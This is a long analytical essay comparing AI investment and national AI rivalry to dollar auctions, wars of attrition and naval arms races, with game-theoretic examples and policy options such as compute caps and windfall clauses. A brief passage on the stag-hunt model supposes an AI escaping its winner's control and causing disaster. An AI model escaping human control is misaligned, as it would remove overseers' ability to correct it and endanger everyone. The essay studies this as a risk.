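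| Spending | How long it lasts | What a lab that quits can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 7 to 40 years | Rent or sell them, possibly for other uses |
| Chips and networking | About six years | Rent or sell them if others want the capacity |
| Training a model | Until better models replace it | Sell access to the model while anyone wants it |
| Serving customers | Used up at once | Stop paying |

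The lifetimes for buildings and chips are those Alphabet uses in its accounts. In the third quarter, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion in those proportions and quits after two years. On paper, the servers have four of their six years left and are worth $43 billion. If the buildings last 20 years, they are worth another $32 billion. The company has lost $25 billion, so its bid was a quarter of what it spent.

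The yearly cost of this spending depends heavily on whether chips really last six years. Newer chips that do the same work for less electricity and money are a bigger threat to that lifespan than wear. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. If the four companies' 2026 spending splits the way Alphabet's does, it adds about $92 billion a year in depreciation (the yearly cost of equipment losing its value) with chips that last six years, and $171 billion with chips that last only three.

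Book values are also a poor guide to what a company could sell its equipment for if it quit. If one lab fails because its rivals have better models, those rivals will probably want its chips to serve their customers, so it can recover its spending fairly easily. Recovery would be hard if every lab failed because customers didn't want AI at a price that covers its cost, since all the labs would be selling at once. In a dollar auction, by contrast, a bidder who loses to a rival recovers nothing, and bidders can't misjudge the prize because they know what it is worth.

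Spending on training comes closest to a true bid. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the four top-ranked labs in November 2024 had all released or updated their best model within the previous three months. OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after another lab took first place from it on a public leaderboard. This looks very much like a dollar auction, because the leader is visible and a fairly small raise is enough to retake the lead.

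But the final training run that produces a model accounts for a small part of the total. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on such runs was roughly tripling every year. At that pace, a single run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion, or half a percent of the four companies' capital spending. Failed and experimental runs are extra and may cost several times as much, and several labs are training models. Even so, most of the reported spending is on equipment that will outlast any one model.

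Anthropic has not yet spent the $895 billion in its long-term commitments. To the extent that the contracts bind, quitting would save only what it could escape by subletting the capacity or paying a fee. If it could escape very little, it has in effect already bid the money, and staying in the race costs it little extra.

Short computing contracts let a lab stop spending sooner, but they cost more. Nolan reports that Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its third-quarter loss. A lab might reasonably pay that premium to avoid an escalation trap, but a lab that was simply short of capacity would pay it too, so the contracts alone don't show why Anthropic did.

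A company's capital spending can also understate its bid. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. Its partners are paying most of the construction cost, even though the capacity is for Meta.

### What second place is worth

The runner-up in a dollar auction gets nothing, but Anthropic and OpenAI each took in at least $10 billion in three months, whichever of them counts as the runner-up in AI. Alphabet even profits when it loses to Anthropic, because it is an investor in the company.

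The labs' products are also similar in quality. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of all other models. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where users compare two answers to the same request, OpenAI's top model had a 55% chance of beating Google's and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. The Austrian institute oiip found that open models were following within months.

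Similarity between models helps the runner-up but hurts the winner, because customers who see little difference will buy the cheaper one. Korinek and Vipra report that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. They describe the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until nobody makes a profit. If the winner gains little over the loser, the prize is small, and rational bidders would spend little to win it.

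The spending makes more sense if the labs expect the gap between them to widen. Training a model costs a lot and serving one more customer costs little, so a lab with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. Korinek and Vipra think this may make the market more concentrated, and the labs could be spending to secure a place in it.

The record so far gives that idea mixed support. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the generative AI market, and Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI, so an early lead in sales didn't secure the market. If the lead keeps changing, the labs have reason to keep spending heavily, as in the contests Deng and colleagues studied, but each also keeps what it earned while ahead.

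### How the bids change the prize

AI companies can enlarge their prize by building more computing power to sell, whereas bidders in a dollar auction compete for a fixed sum. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that third-quarter revenue more than doubled at Google's cloud business and grew 48% at Microsoft's. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company still had more demand than it could supply. A company in that position may be right to build more even if it has no rivals.

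The bidding can also shrink the prize. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI made its GPT-4 models better and more than three times as fast, while the cost of a given amount of output fell by 92%. Customers got most of the benefit. Lower prices may bring in enough new customers to make up for the lower revenue from each, but competition can then push prices down again.

For Google, the prize also includes keeping business it already has. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI is taking business from search. Suppose a successful AI business would add $30 billion, and losing the AI race would cost Google $40 billion of its search business. The difference between winning and losing is then $70 billion, so Google could rationally spend well over $30 billion to win, even though it would end up poorer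 than if nobody had developed AI products.

The spending race also resembles an open auction more than a sealed one, because the companies announce their spending plans every quarter and often raise them. They can see less of what their rivals' money has produced until the labs release it.

### What executives give as their reasons

Asking whether a company's stated reason for spending would still apply if its rivals stopped is a useful test, because a bidder in an escalation trap has no reason to raise its bid once the others stop.

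Hood's reason passes this test, since customers waiting for capacity would still be waiting. The case made by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, largely passes too. He called the opportunity "once in a lifetime" and said Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He admitted it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said "that's not the world that we live in". That remark could refer to impatient customers or to competitors who would serve them first.

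Meta's executives gave falling costs as a reason for spending. The company's AI agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing power to run, but they expect to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year, and profitable once it brings in enough revenue. This reason too would apply if Meta had no rivals, though it might then be cheaper to wait for the efficiency gains before expanding.

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. This is the reason for spending that best fits an escalation trap. He was comparing two future losses. Suppose building too much would waste $20 billion and building too little would cost $100 billion in lost business. Alphabet should then build even if it sees only a one-in-five chance of needing the capacity. Pichai added that surplus infrastructure would still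 be useful elsewhere in the company, which keeps the loss from overbuilding small.

The argument depends on why underinvesting costs a company so much. If customers would otherwise go without, the company faces an ordinary investment decision. If they would go to a rival, every company can make the same argument at once, but they can't all win the business. Pichai spoke of the cost of not being at the frontier, which sounds more like losing customers to a rival.

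None of these executives cited past spending as a reason to continue. That is weak evidence against a sunk-cost effect, because few executives would give investors such a reason even if it influenced them, and they speak on earnings calls partly to impress investors and discourage rivals.

### Who has left the race

Several smaller labs gave up early. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept later that year, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". The buyer gets the people and the technology without formally buying the company. The Inflection deal drew the attention of antitrust authorities for that reason.

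Elon Musk's xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and with the rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Musk already controlled all three, so neither merger removed a bidder. If anything, xAI gained a richer parent. A bidder's wealth can matter more than how highly it values the prize, as it does in the auctions Dekel and colleagues study.

In Bulow and Klemperer's model, the weakest firms leave immediately, until only one more remains than the market can hold. The 2024 deals fit the first part of this prediction, because the companies that left were small and left fairly early. They don't fit as well with the second part, that only one surplus firm remains.

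Companies have joined the AI race as well as left it. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model that ranked third on the leaderboard. In Bulow and Klemperer's economic model, all firms are present at the start and none join later. Demand is also growing too fast to tell how many labs the market can support, so it is impossible to check whether too many remain.

Inflection could also leave on better terms than the cinema owners. In the basic war of attrition, a firm that quits gets nothing, and its rivals gain only from having one less competitor. Inflection's departure brought in $650 million and gave Microsoft most of its staff. Cinema owners had no such buyer, except perhaps for their buildings. A founder who can sell a team now and expects worse offers later has a good reason to leave early, so paid exits should shorten the contest for small labs. But these exits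 also strengthen the remaining bidders, which could make the contest between them more expensive.

The largest labs have stayed in, and a pledge to slow down doesn't count as leaving. Any shake-out among them may follow a fall in demand or funding, as it did with the cinemas. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the one in American railroads could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. Independent labs with large commitments would be the most exposed, because they must pay for capacity out of revenue and new funding, while Amazon and Microsoft can also draw on their other businesses.

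### Three readings of the same accounts

The spending could be sound investment, because demand for AI exceeds supply. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 grew 13-fold from a year earlier. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered late.

Negative cash flow is consistent with this reading, because it is normal when a company expands quickly. Suppose every $100 of equipment earns $25 a year for six years, or $150 in all. A company that invests $100 in the first year, $200 in the second and $400 in the third will earn $25, $75 and $175 in those years. Its yearly cash shortfall grows from $75 to $225, even though each investment eventually returns one and a half times its cost.

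The weak point is that some of the demand that exceeds supply comes from the bidders themselves, because cloud companies have invested in labs that buy their computing power. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Amazon and Alphabet are both investors in Anthropic. This demand will last only if the labs' own customers eventually pay for it.

**Competition may eliminate the profits the labs are competing for.** AI labs can have growing revenue and still make no profit as a group, just as equal bidders make nothing on average in an all-pay auction. The labs' models are close substitutes, prices fall quickly, and each new model makes the last one less valuable. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from one quarter to the next, by Nolan's account, but the company still went from an operating profit to a loss. On this reading, customers benefit from the labs' spending,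 as the auctioneer benefits from the bids in Shubik's dollar auction.

Anthropic's accounts can also support the opposite view. A loss of three cents on the dollar is small for a company growing that fast, and a lab that only wanted to break even could probably do so by expanding a little more slowly. In addition, the best evidence that prices barely covered running costs is from 2024.

The spending may reflect a speculative bubble, in which investors overestimate the prize. That could happen even if only one company were pursuing it. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would take more than 13 years to cover its commitments. Alphabet is selling shares and borrowing to build faster than its profits allow. Its market value fell by about $500 billion in one day in October, although its cloud revenue had just doubled, so investors' estimates of the prize are not very stable.

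However, Anthropic's payments are spread over many years, and if revenue doubled twice more, those 13 years would fall to a little over three. A sharp fall in a share price can also mean that investors are watching costs, which tends to restrain a bubble.

More than one reading can be true at once. Data centres may be a sound investment while training is a wasteful contest, and some labs' investors may be far too optimistic about both. Revenue and capital spending can't show which readings are true, because they would be expected to rise for a time under all three.

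| What to measure | Sound investment | Contest | Bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on serving customers, after the cost of chips | Holds up as rivals expand | Shrinks as rivals expand | Too low even where rivals are few |
| Rent for three-year-old chips | Falls slowly | Falls slowly while rivals need capacity | Collapses |
| Cloud sales to labs that pay with investors' money | A small share | Could be large or small | A large share |
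| Plans of other companies after one cuts back for good | Unchanged or higher | Lower | Lower only if investors lose faith |

The last measurement is the most direct test for an escalation trap, but it only works if a large company cuts back by choice, so Microsoft's late deliveries don't count. Chip rents would help to identify a bubble but wouldn't separate the other two readings. The best evidence for separating those two would be the profit on serving customers, reported separately from the cost of training the next model. If serving customers is very profitable and training uses up all the profit, the labs have a good business and are spending its profits on the contest.

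## What rivalry between states shows

A company that drops out of the AI race can sell its team and rent out its chips, but a government that falls behind has no similar buyer. However, the government can use diplomacy to make threats and deals, which O'Neill's solution to the dollar auction does not allow bidders to do.

### The nuclear arms race as a dollar auction

Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, describes the United States and the Soviet Union as bidding for security and global domination, at a cost that already exceeded what the prize was worth. He relies on classroom auctions run by the psychologist Allan Teger. Teger's players began bidding to win money, but as the price neared a dollar they wanted to recover their losses, save face or punish the other bidder. Each thought the other was forcing the price up and must be crazy to continue.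 In classes of American officer cadets, the audience cheered the bidders on past a dollar and asked for more auctions.

Costanza points out that bidders in the auction know exactly what a dollar is worth, whereas governments in an arms race are unsure what the prize is, let alone its value. He adds that governments are also unsure how much they give up with each bid, because a weapon carries the risk that somebody uses it as well as a price. He expects this uncertainty to make the trap worse, because governments have more to misjudge. Uncertainty could also make the trap less severe, as in Nalebuff and Riley's war of attrition, where uncertainty about the rival reduced total spending because the weaker side often left early.

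Costanza considers four ways to escape, taken from earlier work on social traps. They are changing the rewards, insuring the victims, submitting to a higher authority, and teaching people to avoid traps. He rejects insurance because compensation would be little help after a nuclear war, and he rejects teaching because the superpowers were already in the trap. A world government could end the race, but he thinks the obstacles to creating one may be insurmountable. He also doubts arms treaties, because they leave the incentives unchanged and depend on trust.

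The remaining option is to change the rewards, which Costanza would do by taxing new weapons. In the auction, a bidder at 95 cents who must go to $1.05 needs only a 10% chance of winning to justify the raise. With an 86% tax on the new bid, raising costs a full dollar more than quitting, so even certain victory wouldn't justify it. Costanza tried this in class and found that it stopped the bidding at any level.

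But 86% is enough only because the old bid was untaxed. If the tax had applied from the start, the bidder would already owe tax on the 95 cents, and the raise would cost only another ten cents plus tax. The tax would then have to be 900% to make the raise pointless. A weapons tax that governments expected would therefore have to be very high to stop a race already under way, though a lower one might discourage them from starting.

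The superpowers also had no auctioneer above them to collect the tax. Costanza suggests that non-nuclear countries could form a cartel and threaten to stop trading with countries that didn't pay it. Peace movements also make it harder to build weapons, but perhaps for only one side, whose government may respond by deciding the prize is worth even more.

### When backing down becomes more expensive

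Teger's cheering cadets made it embarrassing to quit. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, builds a similar pressure into a model of international crises. At any point, each of two leaders can start a war, give way or raise the stakes. Giving way brings an "audience cost", such as lost support at home, which grows as the public dispute goes on.

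In an ordinary war of attrition, both sides lose something every day they stay in, but here only the side that backs down suffers the audience cost. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) describes a similar "war of face", in which governments stake their prestige on a prize and only the loser forfeits its stake. A leader who expects to win therefore risks little by staking prestige.

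A simplified example, without private information, shows how audience costs can prolong a crisis. Suppose that the prize is worth $100, war would cost each side $60, and the penalty for backing down starts at zero and rises by $1 a day. After day 60, backing down is worse than war, so neither side will do it. In the equilibrium where both sides quit at random, each has a 1% chance of backing down on the first day. This daily chance falls to about 0.6% by day 60 because the penalty keeps growing. Each side has a 62.5% chance of holding out until day 60, so the chance of war is 39%. If the penalty rises by $2 a day instead, backing down becomes worse than war after day 30, but the chance of war is still 39%.

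Audience costs can also end a crisis immediately. Suppose A's penalty for backing down rises by $2 a day and B's by $1. After day 30, A would prefer war to backing down, while B would still prefer backing down to war. B foresees this and gives way at the start. So audience costs help most when one side is clearly better at committing itself not to back down, and they are most dangerous when both sides are equally good at it.

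In Fearon's full model, neither leader knows how willing the other is to fight. A leader who lets the penalty for backing down grow is probably more willing to fight, so each learns about the other as the crisis goes on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down.

There is little evidence that audience costs decide real crises. Since 1945 leaders have mostly avoided threats that would bind them completely, and voters have cared more about the policy itself than about whether a leader kept to it. Governments can also retreat when they see they have miscalculated. Costanza recounts an example from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, in which Prussia challenged Switzerland over Neuchâtel in 1856, discovered that it had underestimated French and British support for the Swiss, and backed down.

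### Battleships before 1914

The naval race between Britain and Germany lasted much longer than a crisis, and both sides paid for it every year. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. The numbers below come from History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914*, with the British lead calculated by adding up the yearly figures.

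| Year | New British dreadnoughts | New German dreadnoughts | British lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

By 1909 Germany had almost caught up. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the German build-up, thought his fleet would have a chance in the North Sea if Britain had no more than three large warships for every two of his. Counting both battleships and fast battlecruisers, Britain had twelve such ships built or under construction and Germany had ten, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare.

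Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. Many people feared that Germany was secretly speeding up, and a public campaign demanded eight more under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Parliament authorised eight for 1909–10 but offered to cancel four if Germany agreed to negotiate an end to the race. The two governments reached no agreement, and Britain built all eight. Germany had not sped up, as the table shows, so Britain had raised its bid partly in response to a move its rival hadn't made.

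In 1912 Tirpitz asked for three new dreadnoughts a year instead of two. According to Mental Floss, the Kaiser chose a smaller increase after the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the ambassador in London warned that Tirpitz's plan would push Germany towards war with Britain. Military Wiki credits Bethmann Hollweg with ending the race that year. He wanted better relations with Britain, and Germany needed the money for its army because Russia's was growing.

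So Germany quit the naval race, even though it had already paid for 13 dreadnoughts. It quit largely because of a third country that wasn't in the race. This fits the theory of wars of attrition fairly well, since a bidder should quit sooner when its money becomes more valuable elsewhere. Britain also had more to lose, because it was an island that depended on imported food. By Military Wiki's count, Britain had 49 battleships in 1914 and Germany had 29, short of the ratio Tirpitz wanted.

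Leaving the race did not end the hostility between the two countries, and they were at war two years later. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, considers it misleading to call this the prototypical arms race, and sees it as both a result of their hostility and an influence on it. If the hostility came first, limiting ships alone would not have removed the reason for building them.

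### The Washington treaty

After the war, the United States, Britain and Japan began another round of battleship building. They ended it in February 1922, when they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped nearly all new construction of such ships for ten years. The five countries thus slowed the naval contest without leaving it.

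The treaty had no inspectors. It listed by name the ships each country could keep, and any country replacing one had to announce when it laid the keel and how large the new ship would be. Governments could check much of this themselves, because a battleship needs a large shipyard and usually takes years to build. Even *Dreadnought*, which Britain built unusually fast, took 14 months. A rival would probably have noticed a secret battleship long before it was ready to fight, so the detection lag was short compared with the time needed to gain an advantage.

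The size of ships was harder to check than their number. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and Italy and Japan later built some that were heavier. It did not limit how many cruisers a country could have, so countries shifted their competition to cruisers until another treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

Japan had accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made a smaller fleet less risky. Britain's offer in 1909 to cancel four ships gave Germany nothing comparable. An AI agreement that kept one country behind would probably need a similar concession. Compliance would also be harder to check, because a data centre, though as visible as a shipyard, looks much the same from outside whatever model it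 is training.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether any such agreement could last depends partly on what each government would do if it knew the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race anyway. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines when this is true. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

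Two countries at the same pace are equally likely to be first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, each country can expect the following.

| | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Accelerated pace | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is below 20, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 20, each country prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it too. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

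(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because holding back would reduce its chance of winning without reducing the danger. The model makes the strong assumption that an accelerating country creates the full danger even if it loses. If the danger came only from the winner, a cautious country could reduce it by sometimes winning safely. In the example, both countries accelerating would then stop being an equilibrium once *c* exceeded 80.

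Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and countries earn well from existing AI at the normal pace. Sustaining it is harder if accelerating also earns more before AGI arrives, as it may when customers want the newest model.

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar result but draws a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligent AI. Otherwise there is some probability that the winner loses control of it, which is disastrous for everybody. Suppose that winning is worth *W* and disaster costs *D*. A country whose rival has paused should pause too if the probability of disaster is above

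*W* / (*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating but each wants to cooperate only if the other does. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. It also argues that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival has paused won't lose.

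This is correct, but the fear of losing still affects how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. If the risk of disaster is 12%, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to pause too. If the risk is 20%, that threshold falls to 44%. But if losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at a 20% risk is 71%.

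So RAND's analysis and the essay present largely the same theory, despite their titles. In both, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and a game of trust when it is high, and the two sides can get stuck racing in either game. Both models also assume that the two governments agree about the risk. If one thinks it is 5% and the other 20%, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will race too. The essay's title is too strong, because which game the governments are in depends on what they believe about the risk. Lab executives' estimates are only indirect evidence of those beliefs.

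### Which positions in a race are dangerous

In these models, the two countries are equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models a leader and a laggard. In each period, each country can deploy a powerful version of a technology, deploy a safer version, or wait until it understands the technology better.

A country that is far behind has little to gain by taking risks, because it will probably lose anyway. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and close enough to win by cutting corners. The leader may then take more risks as well. In this situation, catching up reduces the danger, because the laggard no longer has to gamble. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous. Greater hostility never reduces the risk in this model.

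Making a technology safer can also backfire, because countries may respond by deploying a more powerful version than they otherwise would. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when countries are more hostile, because very hostile countries are more likely to be using the more powerful version already.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) ask whether rivals should know how capable they both are. Armstrong and colleagues had found that this knowledge could make a race more dangerous, but in their model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues let the weaker side win some of the time. Public knowledge then leads rivals to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut more corners if they find they are close.

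Making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each side know only its own when small leads decide the race, but it is often safer when luck matters more. Progress in AI depends on computing power, new ideas and some luck, which favours openness. But if a short lead lets a country build its next model much faster, small leads could decide the race and secrecy might be safer. Emery and colleagues also find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, because each side then relies partly on the other's caution.

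### The United States and China

Most of the American bid in AI comes from companies, not the government. Those companies have more customers than they can serve, so they would have reason to build even if China had no AI industry. RAND's model, by contrast, assumes that governments guide their companies' choices.

Government policy is better evidence of a race. Several American administrations have restricted exports and investment to slow competitors, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 stresses national leadership. In 2022 Congress subsidised chip factories in the United States, on condition that the companies did not build new factories in China for the most advanced chips. China has invested heavily in making its own chips. Export controls make sense only if there is a rival to slow down, whereas customer demand alone could justify the subsidies.

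Export controls are meant to raise a rival's costs. In an all-pay auction, rivals with unequal costs spend less in total than rivals with equal costs, so the controls could reduce total spending on the contest as well as help the United States win it.

Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that export controls on chips may reduce the danger if they push China far behind, but give it the most reason to cut corners if they keep it a short distance behind and make it more hostile. Controls also give China a reason to build its own supply of chips, which would weaken the controls over time.

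The strongest argument that people overstate the race is that the two countries may want different things. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be focusing more on building the best models and China more on spreading AI through its economy. A country that can profit from AI without inventing it has less to lose by coming second. If the country that comes second in the earlier example gets 70 instead of 20, accelerating gains a country only 7.5 before counting the risk, so a *c* of 10 is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust. But both countries have to value second place this highly. If only China did, the United States would still accelerate, and China would do better to follow.

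Two governments can also race for a prize that neither values. In his 1990 survey, O'Neill describes a model in which two superpowers both know that having more nuclear weapons is militarily pointless. Each believes that its rival knows this too, but is unsure whether its rival believes the same about it, so both keep building. American and Chinese officials could likewise doubt that being first to AGI matters much and still race, because each side worries about how falling behind would look to the other.

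## Changing the prize, the bids or the number of bidders

Costanza's weapons tax would have made each further bid more expensive. A government could instead limit the size of the bids, share out the prize or decide who may compete, and companies could do some of this themselves through contracts and mergers. All of these change what a rival stands to gain from another bid, which sometimes leads to more bidding.

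### Caps on bids

In an all-pay auction, a limit on each bid can raise total spending. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, prove this for two lobbyists who want the same political favour. Suppose again that A values a prize at $100 and B values it at $60. Without a cap they spend $48 on average, $30 from A and $18 from B. With a cap of $29 on each bid, B can match A's highest possible bid and win half the time. That chance is worth $30 to B, so B bids $29. A does the same, and the total rises to $58.

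| Cap on each bid | Average total | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None, or above $30 | $48 | 70% |
| $29 | $58 | 50% |
| $24 | $48 | 50% |
| $15 | $30 | 50% |

Without a cap, A can always bid more than B is willing to pay, and this often keeps B out. The $29 cap removes that threat. A then spends $1 less on average, but B spends $11 more.

A cap can raise total spending only if the rivals value the prize differently. If both valued it at $100, any cap below $50 would reduce the total. If A valued it at $1,000 and B at $60, a $29 cap would raise the total from about $32 to $58. A regulator often has to set the cap before knowing who will be ahead. Matĕjka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower cap always reduces expected spending in this case. In Pastine and Pastine's *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political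 Lobbying*, tightening a cap that already binds also always reduces spending, because the politician awarding the prize favours one lobbyist's policy.

A cap can also attract new bidders. Suppose C values the prize at $54. Without a cap, C stays out because A and B are both stronger. With a cap of $17, all three bid $17 and each has a one-in-three chance of winning, a chance worth $18 to C. The total is $51, whereas A and B alone would have spent $34.

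American politics provides some evidence of this. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* finds that state limits on contributions increased the number of political action committees, though very strict limits reduced it. It explains the increase by the stronger bargaining position that a moderate limit gives lobbyists with politicians, so the finding doesn't confirm Che and Gale's mechanism. Che and Gale note that real spending on congressional elections doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions, but acknowledge that other changes could explain this.

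All of this assumes a rigid cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, consider caps that a bidder can exceed at a higher cost. Suppose the cap is $20, and each dollar above it brings a one-dollar fine. A bidder who would have spent $40 now bids $30 and pays a $10 fine. Each rival's costs and chance of winning stay the same, and only the bids fall. Che and Gale (2006) accept in a reply that the original result needs a rigid cap or something like it. It can still hold, for example, if the penalty is prison instead of a fine and the rivals' costs differ.

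### What a cap on computing power might do

A limit on the computing power each lab may use for training would be a cap of this kind. Che and Gale suggest that limiting each firm's research spending could raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner. If one AI lab were far ahead, a cap might similarly encourage labs that had nearly given up.

But the highest bid may matter more than total spending. In the example with A at $100 and B at $60, the higher bid averages $36 without a cap and can reach $60. With a cap of $29, it is always $29. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a cap could make the race safer even while total spending rises. A cap that brings in more labs is less attractive if every lab adds its own danger.

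Labs with equal computing power also wouldn't tie, because they have different staff and ideas. A cap would therefore shift some of the competition to hiring and research, much as the Washington treaty shifted naval competition to cruisers. The cap would become less effective over time if better methods let labs build more dangerous systems with the same computing power.

Labs can also see some of one another's bids, which makes a cap work differently. In a dollar auction with a 50-cent limit, the first bidder should immediately bid 50 cents, because nobody can top it, and the bidding then ends at half the value of the prize. Labs could rush to a computing limit in the same way, but the first lab to reach the limit would win only if being first gave it a lasting advantage.

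### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see whether it would also make a race safer.

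Suppose winning safely is worth $100 to a firm, seeing its rival win safely is worth $50, and a disaster is worth nothing. The firm values a dollar given to good causes at 80 cents. If the winner pledges half its profits to good causes, winning is worth $90, made up of $50 kept and $40 of value from the donation. Losing is worth $65, made up of $25 from the half the rival keeps and the same $40 from the donation, which the firm values equally whoever makes it. The gap between winning and losing falls from $50 to $25, so the firm has less reason to cut safety.

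The table applies this to Bova and colleagues' standard case, in which two firms learn each other's capabilities before choosing how much safety to give up. The last column shows what each firm expects before it knows which is ahead.

| Share of profits pledged | Value of winning safely | Value of losing safely | Risk of disaster | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $50 | 23% | $58 |
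| Half | $90 | $65 | 13% | $67 |
| All | $80 | $80 | 0% | $80 |

The firms are better off giving everything away because they avoid the disaster, but only if they care enough about the good causes. A firm that valued a donated dollar at less than 58 cents would prefer no clause to one that took everything. The incentive to pledge is stronger in a more dangerous race. With five firms, the risk without a clause is 45%, and each firm would accept a full pledge even if it valued a donated dollar at 33 cents.

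Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. No firm then risks giving up its profits while a rival keeps its own, but a single refusal, perhaps by a foreign lab, would prevent the clause from taking effect.

They also argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, which seems too optimistic. In the example with a full pledge, the leader expects $80 by staying in the clause. A leader with a large enough advantage could be more than 80% safe without the clause, and would then expect more than $80 by leaving. That happens in 64% of races between two such firms. The leader would prefer a smaller pledge to a full one, so it might be less likely to withdraw from one, but even with half the profits pledged it would want to leave in 60% of races.

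Somebody would therefore have to enforce the promise. Bova and colleagues repeat O'Keefe's warning that a company with enormous profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. A tax on extreme profits wouldn't need the companies' agreement, but a government would struggle to collect it from a foreign winner.

A company's legal structure is another way to enforce a promise. OpenAI used to cap its shareholders' returns. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap was partly meant to avoid an incentive to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. When OpenAI later changed its structure, California's attorney general investigated for a year and a half and obtained concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A public official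 can therefore sometimes influence such promises, but this one was protecting charitable assets, which most companies don't have.

### Prizes for coming second

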